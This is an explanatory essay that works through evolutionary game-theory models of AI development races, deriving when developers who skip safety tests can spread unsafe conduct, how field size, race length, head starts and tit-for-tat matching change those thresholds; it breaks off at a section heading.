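# Whether risk-taking laggards can erode the safety norms of leading AI developers

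## The race model and what it means for a safety norm to be invaded

In an AI race, several developers, usually companies or states, compete to be first to build a powerful AI system. Taking precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour or holding back its release until the tests are done, slows a developer relative to rivals who skip them. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of this work uses a branch called evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of working out their best move.

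In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival American firms soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a similar open letter. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts these events and identifies the obvious obstacle, which is that a firm that holds back has no assurance that its competitors will do the same.

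Suppose that four developers lead the field and that all four run full tests before every release. Each bears the cost of testing and expects the other three to do the same. The field has a safety norm when nearly all developers behave this way and expect the others to. One or two laggards trail the four and skip the tests. ("Leader" and "laggard" refer only to position in the race, not to how careful a developer is.) The norm could fail in three ways. The laggards might benefit from skipping tests, and others might then copy them. The leaders might drop their own precautions in response to the laggards, which is called matching. Or the laggards might overtake leaders who keep running full tests, so that the norm survives only among developers who no longer lead.

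Evolutionary models deal mainly with the copying. Most of those about AI descend from a single game.

### The race game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers over W rounds of development. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes playing unsafe as "skipping some tests just to speed up the process". A safe round reduces the developer's payoff by c and moves it forward at speed 1. An unsafe round avoids that reduction and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. A developer that always plays safe needs W rounds to finish, while one that always plays unsafe needs W/s. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the unsafe developer finishes after about 67 rounds, when its safe rival still has a third of the way to go.

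Each round, the two developers split a benefit b from the market for intermediate products in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a much larger prize, B, which they split equally if they tie.

Unsafe play carries two dangers. A developer who never takes precautions loses everything it has gained with probability p_r, the setback risk, and one who skips precautions in half of its rounds runs half that risk. An unsafe developer may also be found out in any round, with probability p_fo, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round.

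The payoffs for a single round follow from this. Each cell shows what the developer in the left-hand column earns.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

Two safe developers move at the same speed, so they split the market evenly, and each pays c for its precautions. A safe developer facing an unsafe one still pays c but gets the smaller share of the market, b/(s + 1), unless its rival is caught, in which case it gets the whole market. The unsafe developer pays nothing for precautions and, if it isn't caught, takes the larger share. When both are unsafe, each gets half the market if neither is caught, all of it if only the other is caught, and nothing if it is caught itself. The last cell gives the average of these payoffs. Setting p_fo to zero gives the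 simpler game in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020).

The two basic strategies for the whole race are Always Safe and Always Unsafe. (Han and colleagues add a third, Conditionally Safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move.) The next table gives the average payoff per round, where "round income" stands for the matching cell of the table above.

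| | Against Always Safe | Against Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | B/(2W) + round income | round income only |
| Always Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + round income) | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + round income) |

Two Always Safe developers finish together and share the prize, spread over W rounds. When an Always Safe developer meets an Always Unsafe one, the safe developer earns only its round income. The unsafe developer takes the whole prize in fewer rounds, which accounts for the factor s. It keeps these gains only if no setback occurs, so they are multiplied by 1 − p_r. Two Always Unsafe developers tie and split the prize equally, and each runs its own risk of losing its share.

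How these cells compare depends heavily on the length of the race. The final prize outweighs the earnings along the way in a short race (B/W is much larger than b), while the earnings matter more in a long one. Han and colleagues mostly use c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. At W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a market worth 4 per round. At W = 1,000,000, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and hardly matters. With those values and no detection, the formulas give the following:

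| Who earns it | Short race, p_r = 0.6 | Short race, p_r = 0.7 | Long race, p_r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against Always Safe | 51 | 51 | 1.005 |
| Always Safe, against Always Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| Always Unsafe, against Always Safe | 61.0 | 45.7 | 0.725 |
| Always Unsafe, against Always Unsafe | 30.8 | 23.1 | 0.602 |

The first column of figures describes a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers get 30.8 each, while two safe ones would get 51 each. When the setback risk rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a developer does better by matching its rival, whether safe or unsafe. The stag hunt is the more interesting case here because a safety norm can hold for a while and then break down.

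Two features of the payoffs deserve some suspicion. First, an unsafe developer that is detected loses its market income for the round but none of the prize, so detection is a very mild penalty in a short race. Second, a setback wipes out the gains of the developer who skipped the tests but doesn't affect its careful rival, which is not how most people imagine an AI catastrophe. Developers in this game are careful because they fear wrecking their own project. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the safe rival loses some or all of its payoff, but this made little difference in short races because, as the table shows, a safe developer who has already lost the race has only 0.6 per round left to lose.

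### How conduct spreads

Han and colleagues place these developers in a population, typically of 100, in which everyone races everyone else. A developer's success is its average payoff over all those races. From time to time one developer, A, compares itself with another, B, and copies B's strategy with a probability that rises with the difference between their payoffs, f_A and f_B:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

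This is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) borrowed from statistical physics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The parameter β sets how strongly earnings influence copying. At β = 0, a developer has a 50% chance of copying another, whatever either earns. When β is very large, developers always copy someone who earns more and never someone who earns less. Han and colleagues mostly use β = 0.1, at which a developer has a 73% chance of copying another that earns ten units more. The better-off developer still has a 27% chance of copying the worse-off one. Such mistakes average out in a huge population, but Traulsen and his co-authors stress that they can decide the outcome in a small one.

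Whether firms imitate like this is an open question. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets β to 1, citing laboratory measurements of how people imitate one another. But people in a laboratory can see each other's scores, while developers can only partly see their rivals' safety work and the returns on skipping it.

Developers also very occasionally try a strategy that nobody around them is using. Han and colleagues assume this is so rare that the population settles on a single strategy before the next experiment begins. At most two strategies therefore coexist at any time, and the population spends nearly all its time in uniform states, where every developer uses the same strategy. Their main output is the share of time the population spends in each of these states. When they report that Always Unsafe dominates,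 they mean that over a very long run the population is unsafe most of the time. This result doesn't measure how soon or how easily a careful population would become unsafe.

### Four ways to measure whether a norm holds

Take a short race and 100 developers, all of them Always Safe, and let one switch to Always Unsafe.

Invasion is the spread of a rare strategy through a population because it earns more than the established one. At a setback risk of 0.6, a lone unsafe developer earns 61 on average and the others about 50.5, so they tend to copy it and the invasion begins. At a risk of 0.7, the unsafe developer averages only 45.7 while the others still earn about 50.5, so it will most likely go back to being safe.

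That changes if enough developers deviate at once. Each additional unsafe developer hurts the safe ones more than the other unsafe ones, because a safe developer earns almost nothing in a race against an unsafe one. The critical share is the fraction of unsafe developers above which unsafe conduct earns more than safe conduct and spreads. In the short race, at a setback risk of 0.7, it is just under a fifth. With eighteen unsafe developers in the hundred, the safe ones are still slightly ahead, and with nineteen they are behind. In the long race, at the same setback risk, the critical share is about 99%. At a setback risk of 0.6 in the short race, a single unsafe developer is enough for unsafe conduct to spread. Traulsen and colleagues show that a population near such a tipping point can still drift across it by chance, and that the transition between the two outcomes gets sharper as β rises.

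Risk dominance is a cruder way to compare two strategies. The risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more when half the population plays each. In the short race with a setback risk of 0.7, safe developers in an evenly split population earn about 26 on average and unsafe ones about 34. Always Unsafe is therefore risk-dominant, even though a single unsafe developer in an otherwise safe population earns less than the safe developers do. In a game with a tipping point, Always Unsafe is risk-dominant exactly when the critical share of unsafe developers is below one half.

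The last measure, fixation probability, accounts for luck. It is the chance that a strategy newly adopted by one developer spreads to the whole population. If payoffs made no difference, that chance would be 1 in 100 in a population of 100, which is the usual benchmark. For the short race with β at 0.1, Han and colleagues' formula gives a lone unsafe developer a chance of about 65% when the setback risk is 0.6, but only roughly 1 in 1,100 when the risk is 0.7.

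At the same setback risk of 0.7, a lone safe developer has less than a one in 10^40 chance of converting an unsafe population. The safety norm seldom breaks, but once broken it does not come back, so over a long enough run the population is almost always unsafe. Risk dominance captures this asymmetry. In large populations, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher fixation probability, and under the Fermi rule this holds for any value of β (*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, 2008). Unsafe conduct can therefore be risk-dominant even when a single reckless laggard is very unlikely to topple the norm.

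The protection that the safety norm had in a population of 100 disappears when there are only a few developers, as there are at the frontier of AI. Suppose the four careful leaders from the beginning face a single unsafe rival in a short race with a setback risk of 0.7. The rival averages 45.7, less than the 51 it would have made by staying safe, but each leader now loses one of its four races and averages only 38.4. A firm that maximised its own profit would therefore stay safe. Under the Fermi rule, though, the leaders compare their payoffs only with the rival's, so they are more likely than not to copy it.

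### Where a laggard could come in

All developers in the basic game have the same costs and speeds and start from the same position. A developer falls behind only by choosing the slower, safe approach, so an unsafe developer always finishes ahead of a safe one. The game therefore has an unsafe minority but no unsafe laggards. This leaves a gap between the model and the question, because a developer that starts far enough behind might skip every safety test and still not catch up.

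Later work adds inequality in three ways. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that the earlier formal models treat the population as homogeneous, and they instead give developers different positions in a network. Each developer races and copies only its neighbours, and a few hubs have far more neighbours than the rest. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs over all its races, so a hub can accumulate a large total, and many neighbours can copy it. A poorly connected developer is a laggard only in the loose sense that it has less influence; its technology need not be worse.

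A model in which one side has a head start is closer to the ordinary meaning of "leader" and "laggard". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, with a capability gap between them. Each either races towards superintelligence or pauses for safety. For some values of the gap and of the severity of a catastrophe, the result is an outcome called Subversion, in which the Frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the Laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Neither state copies the other, and the Frontrunner may lose its lead because it kept to its precautions.

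Fudenberg and Koh also model a capability gap, between two firms that can change their speed at any moment. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of a safety threshold that advances at its own steady rate. A follower that races therefore doesn't add to the danger until it catches up with the leader. In the evolutionary game, by contrast, an unsafe developer runs its full risk whatever its position in the race.

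The remaining approach is to let the players' positions emerge from play. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of the race in which a safe round moves a player forward one step and an unsafe round moves them one and a half. The two players start level. If one plays safe in the first round and the other doesn't, the safe player falls half a step behind and has to decide whether to keep playing safe.

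## When a small unsafe minority can spread in a fully connected field

In the simplest version of the race, all developers start from the same position and everyone races everyone else. Only the risk of a setback deters them from skipping tests, so a safety norm survives if that risk is high enough. The threshold depends on how many developers are already unsafe, how many there are in total, and what happens to the prize when an unsafe winner fails.

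### Three thresholds for a short race

In a short race, the prize is so much larger than the market that ignoring the market and the cost of precautions changes the results very little. It is also convenient to measure payoffs in units of B/W, the prize per round, so that two safe developers who share the prize earn 1/2 each. The payoffs then shrink to this:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
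|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | q | q/2 |

Here q = (1 − p_r) × s. An unsafe developer finishes sooner, which multiplies its payoff per round by s, but it keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. At the usual speed of s = 1.5, q is 0.6 when the setback risk p_r is 0.6, and 0.15 when p_r is 0.9.

An all-safe field earns more than an all-unsafe one if 1/2 is greater than q/2, so q must be below 1. This requires the risk p_r to exceed the welfare threshold of 1 − 1/s, or 0.33. Below this threshold, developers as a group earn more if they all skip their tests.

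One unsafe developer in a large safe field earns q, because all its rivals are safe. The safe developers earn almost exactly 1/2, because they seldom meet it. They stay ahead if q is below 1/2, which requires p_r to exceed 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Above this resistance threshold, a safety norm can withstand a rare unsafe developer.

Risk dominance is a stricter condition. If half the field is unsafe, a safe developer earns 1/4 on average and an unsafe one earns 3q/4. The safe developer earns more only if q is below 1/3, so p_r must exceed 1 − 1/(3s), which is 0.78 here.

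Han and colleagues derive the welfare and risk-dominance thresholds in their paper. The resistance threshold does not appear there, but it follows from their payoffs by the arithmetic above. All three rise with the speed that a developer gains by skipping tests:

| Speed of unsafe development (s) | Welfare threshold | Resistance threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
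| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

When s = 1.1, skipping tests makes a developer only a tenth faster, yet it takes a 55% chance of losing everything to deter developers from skipping them. This is because a tie gives each developer half the prize, while winning by a single round gives the winner all of it. Most of the temptation comes from breaking the tie, which any speed advantage can do.

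### How large the minority has to be

The same payoffs give the critical share. Let x be the unsafe fraction of a large field. A safe developer wins half the prize against each safe rival and nothing against the rest, so it averages (1 − x)/2. An unsafe developer averages q(1 − x) + qx/2, which simplifies to q(1 − x/2). Setting the two equal and solving for x gives

critical share = (1 − 2q) / (1 − q)

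Han and colleagues don't give this formula either, though it needs nothing beyond their payoffs.

| Setback risk | q | Critical share of unsafe developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | none: a single one is enough |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 82% |

The size of an unsafe minority matters only when the risk of a setback from skipping tests is between 0.67 and 0.78. Below that range, one unsafe developer can start the spread, while above it the spread requires a majority. An unsafe fifth of the field can overturn the norm only if the risk is below about 0.70. Probably no one could estimate the risk precisely enough to tell whether a real field was above or below that threshold.

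All these risks are very high. At a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer loses everything in six races out of ten and still earns more on average than its careful rivals. If cutting corners gives a developer, say, a one-in-five chance of ruining its own project, then in this model nothing protects a safety norm among evenly matched competitors in a short race.

### The compliance, dilemma and innovation zones

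Han and colleagues use the welfare and risk-dominance thresholds to divide short races into three zones. In the compliance zone, where the setback risk is above 0.78, safe conduct is both better for developers as a group and favoured by imitation. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, developers would earn more if all were safe, but imitation favours unsafe conduct. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe conduct is both more profitable for the group and more likely to spread.

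Their simulations of 100 developers match this division. Always Unsafe dominates at a setback risk of 0.6, while Always Safe and Conditionally Safe dominate at 0.9. Unsafe developers had a 50% chance of detection in every round, which hardly matters when the final prize is so large. The boundaries also persisted when Han and colleagues varied the strength of imitation from 0.001 to 0.1 and when they removed Conditionally Safe from the population.

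The resistance threshold, at 0.67, splits the dilemma zone in two. Between 0.33 and 0.67, one developer breaking a safety norm is enough to undo it. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the norm resists isolated deviants, although a large population is still unsafe most of the time in the long run. Simulated frequencies therefore can't distinguish the two ranges, so they can't show whether one or two reckless firms could undo an existing norm.

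In the innovation zone, the model seems to imply that developers should skip tests. Han and colleagues warn that enforcing safety there would destroy welfare, but they define welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else an accident might hurt. The zone also depends on counting payoffs *per round*. A faster developer wins the same prize in fewer rounds, so its payoff per round rises by a factor of s. Counting this way makes sense if the developer can start another race immediately. If the prize can be won only once, counting payoffs per race seems more natural, and s then drops out of q. The welfare threshold falls to zero, so the innovation zone vanishes, while the resistance threshold falls to 0.50 and the risk-dominance threshold to 0.67. A norm would then be easier to defend, though it would still need a 50% setback risk to withstand a single deviant.

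### What a careful runner-up gets

This game has a tipping point because a safe developer gets none of the prize when it races an unsafe one. Each developer that turns unsafe therefore reduces the income of those that stay safe, making safety less attractive. The safe developer's zero share follows from two assumptions, both of which are open to question.

The more obvious assumption is that the winner takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this and neighbouring fields, criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. AI development need not take that form, and the review mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing extraordinary AI profits widely, and joint testing between laboratories. If the runner-up keeps a quarter of the prize, an unsafe winner earns 0.75q against a safe rival, which earns 0.25 instead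 of nothing. The resistance threshold then falls from 0.67 to 0.56 and the risk-dominance threshold from 0.78 to 0.60. At a setback risk of 0.7, where an unsafe fifth of the field could tip the norm under winner-takes-all, safe developers now earn more than unsafe ones, however many unsafe ones there are.

The other assumption is that when an unsafe developer wins and then suffers a setback, its safe rival still gets nothing and the prize disappears. This might be right if the setback is a scandal or an accident that ruins the whole market. It is less plausible if the leading project merely fails, because the careful developer in second place could then carry on and win.

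Suppose instead that a surviving rival collects the prize whenever an unsafe developer fails. Against an unsafe rival, a safe developer now earns p_r, the chance that the rival fails, instead of zero. An unsafe developer's payoff against another unsafe one also rises, from q/2 to q(1 + p_r)/2, because it sometimes collects the whole prize. The resistance threshold stays at 0.67, but above it there is no longer a critical share, since Always Safe earns more in any mixture of the two strategies. Between about 0.54 and 0.67, each strategy does better when it is rare, so a few unsafe developers could persist among many safe ones without taking over the field.

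So the claim that a modest unsafe minority can overturn a norm that resists a single deviant depends on the assumption that careful developers get nothing when they come second. The claim that a lone deviant can profit at risks below 0.67 is more robust. It still holds after the change in who inherits the prize, though sharing the prize with the runner-up weakens it.

### A field of six developers

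The thresholds so far assume a large population, and Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers. Frontier AI has far fewer, so the calculation is worth repeating with six developers who race one another in pairs.

In a small field, a single deviant makes a noticeable difference to everyone else. It earns q, as before, but each safe developer now loses one of its five races. The safe developers average 4/5 of 1/2, or 0.4, so they stay ahead of the deviant only if q is below 0.4. For a field of Z developers, the resistance threshold becomes

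p_r > 1 − (Z − 2) / (2s(Z − 1))

which is 0.73 for six developers and 0.67 for a hundred.

Whether the deviant's strategy actually takes over also depends on luck, which the fixation probability measures. Let D(j) be the average payoff of unsafe developers minus that of safe ones when j developers are unsafe. Under the copying rule that Han and colleagues use, the chance that one unsafe developer converts the other Z − 1 is

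ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β[D(1) + D(2) + … + D(i)]))

where the sum runs over i from 1 to Z − 1. The terms in the sum reflect how easily the process can go into reverse. If unsafe developers are well ahead at every stage, the terms are tiny and ρ is close to 1. If they start out behind, the early terms are large and ρ is small.

For six developers, with B/W at 100 and the imitation strength β at 0.1, the simplified payoffs give βD(j) = q(11 − j) − (5 − j). At a setback risk of 0.6, βD(j) is 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 for one to five unsafe developers. The sum in the formula for ρ is then 0.148, so ρ, the chance that one unsafe developer's behaviour spreads to all six, is 1/1.148, or 0.87. At a risk of 0.9, the values of βD(j) are −2.5, −1.65, −0.8, 0.05 and 0.9, so unsafe developers earn less than safe ones until there are four of them. The sum is about 406, and ρ falls to 0.0025. If payoffs made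 no difference, ρ would be one in six, or 0.17.

The next table adds some intermediate risks, along with the chance that one safe developer converts an unsafe field.

| Setback risk | One unsafe developer converts five safe ones | One safe developer converts five unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.87 | less than 0.000001 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.0002 |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
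| 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

The six-developer field differs most from the large population at a risk of 0.7. With the same simplified payoffs, a lone deviant has a better than even chance of taking over a field of six, but only roughly a 1 in 700 chance in a field of 100 (about 1 in 1,100 with the full payoffs). At 0.75, which is above the resistance threshold for six developers, the deviant starts at a disadvantage but still succeeds more often than it would by chance alone, because one lucky conversion is enough to put it ahead.

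Field size also affects the long run. With six developers, the two columns of the table are equal at a setback risk of 0.83, compared with 0.78 in a large population. If the risk is 0.8 and developers very occasionally try the other strategy, a field of 100 would be safe nearly all the time, but a field of six would be unsafe about 88% of the time. In the smaller field, about one in eleven attempts at the unsafe strategy breaks the safety norm, while about one in eighty attempts at the safe strategy restores it.

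These probabilities are sensitive to the strength of imitation, β, which nobody has measured for AI firms. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* mostly sets β to 0.01 instead of 0.1. With that value, the deviant's chance of taking over falls to 0.28 at a setback risk of 0.6 and rises to 0.12 at a risk of 0.9. Both are fairly close to chance, so in a small field of weak imitators, the setback risk only modestly affects whether the norm survives a given deviant.

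### More than two developers in a race

Racing in pairs is a simplification, and Han and colleagues also analyse races among N developers drawn at random from the larger population. In a short race, all unsafe participants finish together and split the prize. Safe participants win a share only if everyone in their race is safe.

The welfare threshold stays at 1 − 1/s. The risk-dominance threshold rises to

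p_r > 1 − 1 / (N × H_N × s)

where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. With two developers this is the earlier formula, since 2 × 1.5 is 3. With five, the threshold is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The dilemma zone therefore expands and the compliance zone shrinks towards nothing. Han and colleagues explain that a larger race is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and one is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

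Each of N safe developers earns 1/N of the prize, while a lone deviant takes all of it, so the resistance threshold rises to 1 − 1/(Ns), or 0.87 for five developers. The critical share changes even more. At a setback risk of 0.9, unsafe conduct has to reach 82% of the field before it earns more than safe conduct in two-way races, but only about 13% in five-way races. When 13% of the field is unsafe, a safe developer has a 57% chance of drawing four safe rivals, and even then it splits the prize five ways.

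When developers race in pairs, a safe developer can do well against careful rivals even if it loses to reckless ones. But when all developers compete for one prize, the reckless ones reduce everyone else's chance of winning. This is the basic model's strongest support for the idea that a small minority can overturn a norm.

In the extreme case, all six developers compete in a single race. At a risk of 0.9, one unsafe developer earns 15 per round on average, less than the roughly 16.7 it would have earned by staying safe and sharing the prize six ways. But the five safe developers earn almost nothing, so the unsafe one looks successful by comparison. Under the copying rule, the chance that its behavior spreads to the whole field is about 0.68, compared with 0.0025 when developers race in pairs.

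*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a later version of the game to more than two companies. As in the main analysis by Han and colleagues, setbacks are private, so a company with a failed draw loses everything it has earned, including any prize, but the other companies keep their earnings.

### Setbacks that hit the careful too

Han and colleagues also modelled setbacks that reduce the safe rival's payoff by a fraction γ, as well as harming the unsafe developer. This did not change the thresholds for short races, even at γ = 1 and with more than two developers. In long races, it made unsafe conduct slightly more common, because it lowered the payoff of safe developers without changing that of unsafe ones.

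That last result follows from how imitation works, though it may seem perverse. A setback makes recklessness look bad if it hits only reckless developers, but if it hits careful ones too, caution also looks worse than it did before.

Even in the version with shared setbacks, an unsafe developer suffers from its own disasters but not from those of an unsafe rival, and developers outside the race are unaffected. If any disaster instead wiped out the whole field, everyone's expected payoff would fall by the same proportion. Unsafe developers would then always stay ahead of safe ones because they win the races. Pure imitators would spread unsafe conduct at any level of risk short of certainty, because only the risk of a private setback had deterred it.

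A firm that looks ahead would reason differently, because it would count the danger that its own conduct adds to its own future. Fudenberg and Koh model this kind of firm, with two competitors facing a common disaster hazard, and find that fear of the disaster can be a reason for restraint. The two approaches differ on whether a greater common danger helps a safety norm because one assumes that developers look at their rivals' results and the other that they look at the consequences of their own choices.

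### Whether a few large firms behave like imitators

Evolutionary models fit best when there are many players, each with little information and little influence on the rest. Han puts companies and nations together in one population of development teams, which increases the number of players. But a government and a company can't easily adopt each other's strategies, and so few organisations can build the most advanced AI systems that each can keep track of the others individually.

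A developer that cares only about its own payoff compares q, what it earns by deviating, with the 1/2 it would earn by staying safe. This gives a resistance threshold of 0.67 whatever the size of the field. An imitator compares itself with the deviant, who has just taken some of its income, and in the six-developer example this raises the threshold to 0.73. At risks between those two values, the norm would survive among self-interested firms but would probably break down among imitators. The gap is much wider when all six compete in one race. Self-interest would then protect the norm from a lone deviant at any risk above 0.89, while imitation wouldn't protect it at all.

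Imitation doesn't always make a safety norm look weaker. Developers in the model compare average payoffs over many races, but a real firm may see only one or two. At a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe developer in a large safe field averages 60 per round against 50 for the others, so they tend to copy it. In a single race, however, it gets either 150 or nothing, and nothing is more likely. If its rivals wait to see how that race turns out, they copy it only about 40% of the time, and the unsafe developer returns to safe conduct about 60% of the time when it makes the same comparison. When developers judge by single outcomes, unsafe conduct tends to spread only if the setback risk is below one half. A run of visible failures could therefore protect a norm that average payoffs would undermine, and an early lucky success could damage it.

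To copy a shortcut, a firm also has to know about it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys its systems, after a delay. They find that a longer delay makes it more tempting to abandon a slower pace, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The same delay should have roughly the opposite effect on imitators, at least for a while, because they can't copy a shortcut until they can see that it has worked.

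A little evidence supports the evolutionary approach. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies to the choices of people who played their race game. The model reproduced the direction in which behaviour changed with risk, including the fall in unsafe play at the highest risk level. However, the players were individuals in pairs, and a match in direction doesn't establish that they were copying successful strategies, because people who weighed the risk for themselves would also have played safe more often as it rose.

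Perhaps the best defence of the model is to read "copying" more loosely. Investors might move their money from a careful firm to a reckless one that is doing well, and new firms might imitate it. The reckless strategy would then spread even if no existing firm changed its strategy. This is plausible, but it describes a field that firms enter and leave, whereas the published model has a fixed number of developers who revise their strategies. Its fixation probabilities are better treated as illustrations of how fragile a norm can be than as forecasts for particular companies.

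### Adding a head start

None of these results is about laggards, because the unsafe developers start with the same capabilities as everyone else. No published invasion analysis appears to explicitly make the unsafe minority less capable; Cimpeanu and colleagues vary only how many rivals a developer races and copies. Other models do include a capability gap. Fudenberg and Koh cite one from 2024 by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which examines how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. But these are equilibrium models, in which firms choose their best response and strategies don't spread by imitation.

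The race game allows a rough estimate of how far behind a laggard can start and still win. In a 100-step race, a laggard that skips all its tests finishes in about 67 rounds, so it can beat a safe leader only if it starts less than 33 steps behind. If the gap is larger, the laggard loses whether or not it skips tests, so its recklessness doesn't threaten the leaders' chance of winning the prize.

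A laggard within those 33 steps has a stronger incentive to be unsafe than any developer in the basic game. If it takes precautions, it loses to every leader and gets none of the prize. A developer that started level would give up half the prize in each race by gambling, but the laggard has practically nothing to lose. Skipping tests therefore benefits the laggard at almost any setback risk short of certainty, including risks well inside the compliance zone. The resistance threshold, which protected the norm by making deviation unprofitable, doesn't apply to this laggard.

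Whether the leaders then follow is a separate calculation. Suppose that there are five safe leaders and one unsafe laggard within reach of them, and that they race in pairs. A leader that stays safe wins half the prize against each of the other four leaders and loses to the laggard, for an average of 0.4. A leader that drops its precautions beats everyone, including the laggard, because it now has the same speed as well as a head start. It earns q. Staying safe is the better choice only if q is below 0.4, which again requires a setback risk above 0.73. (The head start shortens the leader's races and so raises its payoff per round, but it does this equally for both choices.)

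In a larger field, leaders do better by staying safe as long as unsafe laggards make up less than 1 − 2q of it. At a setback risk of 0.7, this threshold is 10% of the field, compared with 18% when everyone starts level. At a risk of 0.9, it is 70%, compared with 82%. Laggards who are close enough to win are thus more likely to cut corners than level competitors would be, and it takes fewer of them to make safety the worse choice for leaders.

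## Whether leaders who match unsafe rivals protect the norm

The leaders' most obvious reply to a laggard that skips its tests is to skip their own. The threat of matching can protect the norm, because a laggard that expects it has less to gain from cutting corners and may stay safe. But if the laggard cuts corners anyway, leaders who carry out the threat damage the norm, and the field then has several unsafe projects instead of one. In a two-way race where each unsafe developer has a 55% chance of a setback, matching raises the chance of at least one setback from 55% to about 80%, assuming the setbacks are independent.

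The race models represent matching with the Conditionally Safe strategy, which starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. Game theorists call this tit-for-tat. All developers in these models start level, so one that matches its rival is careful but not yet a leader.

### Why the length of the race matters

In a short race of 100 steps between a Conditionally Safe developer and an Always Unsafe one, the unsafe developer gains half a step in the first round and keeps that lead because both then move at the same speed. It therefore finishes first and takes the whole prize. At a setback risk of 0.7, its payoff averages 45.7 per round against an Always Safe rival and 45.6 against a Conditionally Safe one, so matching does almost nothing to deter it.

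In a long race, a half-step lead hardly matters, because developers earn most of their money from the market during the race. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, an unsafe developer earns 2.4 per round against a safe rival but only 2 against an unsafe one, and it keeps these earnings with probability 1 − p_r. Two safe developers earn 1 each. An Always Safe population therefore resists a rare unsafe developer if 1 > 2.4 × (1 − p_r), which requires a setback risk above 0.58. A Conditionally Safe population resists one if 1 > 2 × (1 − p_r), so a risk above 0.50 is enough.

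Han and colleagues don't report these resistance thresholds, but their payoffs imply them for a race of any length:

| Rounds in the race | Prize per round | Always Safe resists above | Conditionally Safe resists above | All-safe field earns more than all-unsafe field above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.665 | 0.664 | 0.338 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.655 | 0.647 | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.615 | 0.571 | 0.455 |
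| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.584 | 0.501 | 0.499 |

In the longest races, the last two columns converge on 0.50 because an unsafe developer whose rival promptly matches it spends almost the whole race against an unsafe rival. It therefore earns what every developer would earn in an all-unsafe field, so it does better by staying safe exactly when the whole field would do better by staying safe.

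Matching fails in the short race because it comes one round too late. If the matching developer could make up the lost half-step and tie, the same reasoning would apply to the short race. The unsafe developer would then get half the prize instead of all of it, and the resistance threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.33.

Matching also adds little in the race game from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, which lasts nine rounds on average and has a prize of 100. Always Safe does better against itself than Always Unsafe does against it if the setback risk is above 0.515. For Conditionally Safe, the threshold is about 0.502, based on the experiment's payoffs.

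Even in a long race, the threat to match an unsafe rival adds protection only at setback risks between 0.50 and 0.58. The threat is credible there because a developer facing an unsafe rival prefers to match at any setback risk (p_r) below 0.70. It earns 2 × (1 − p_r) per round if it matches and 0.6 if it stays safe.

Matching matters more when several developers are unsafe. At a setback risk of 0.6 in a long race, an Always Safe norm withstands a single unsafe developer but has a critical share of about 17%. A Conditionally Safe norm has no critical share at that risk, because its followers earn more than unsafe developers no matter how many unsafe developers there are.

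### A missing risk in the payoffs

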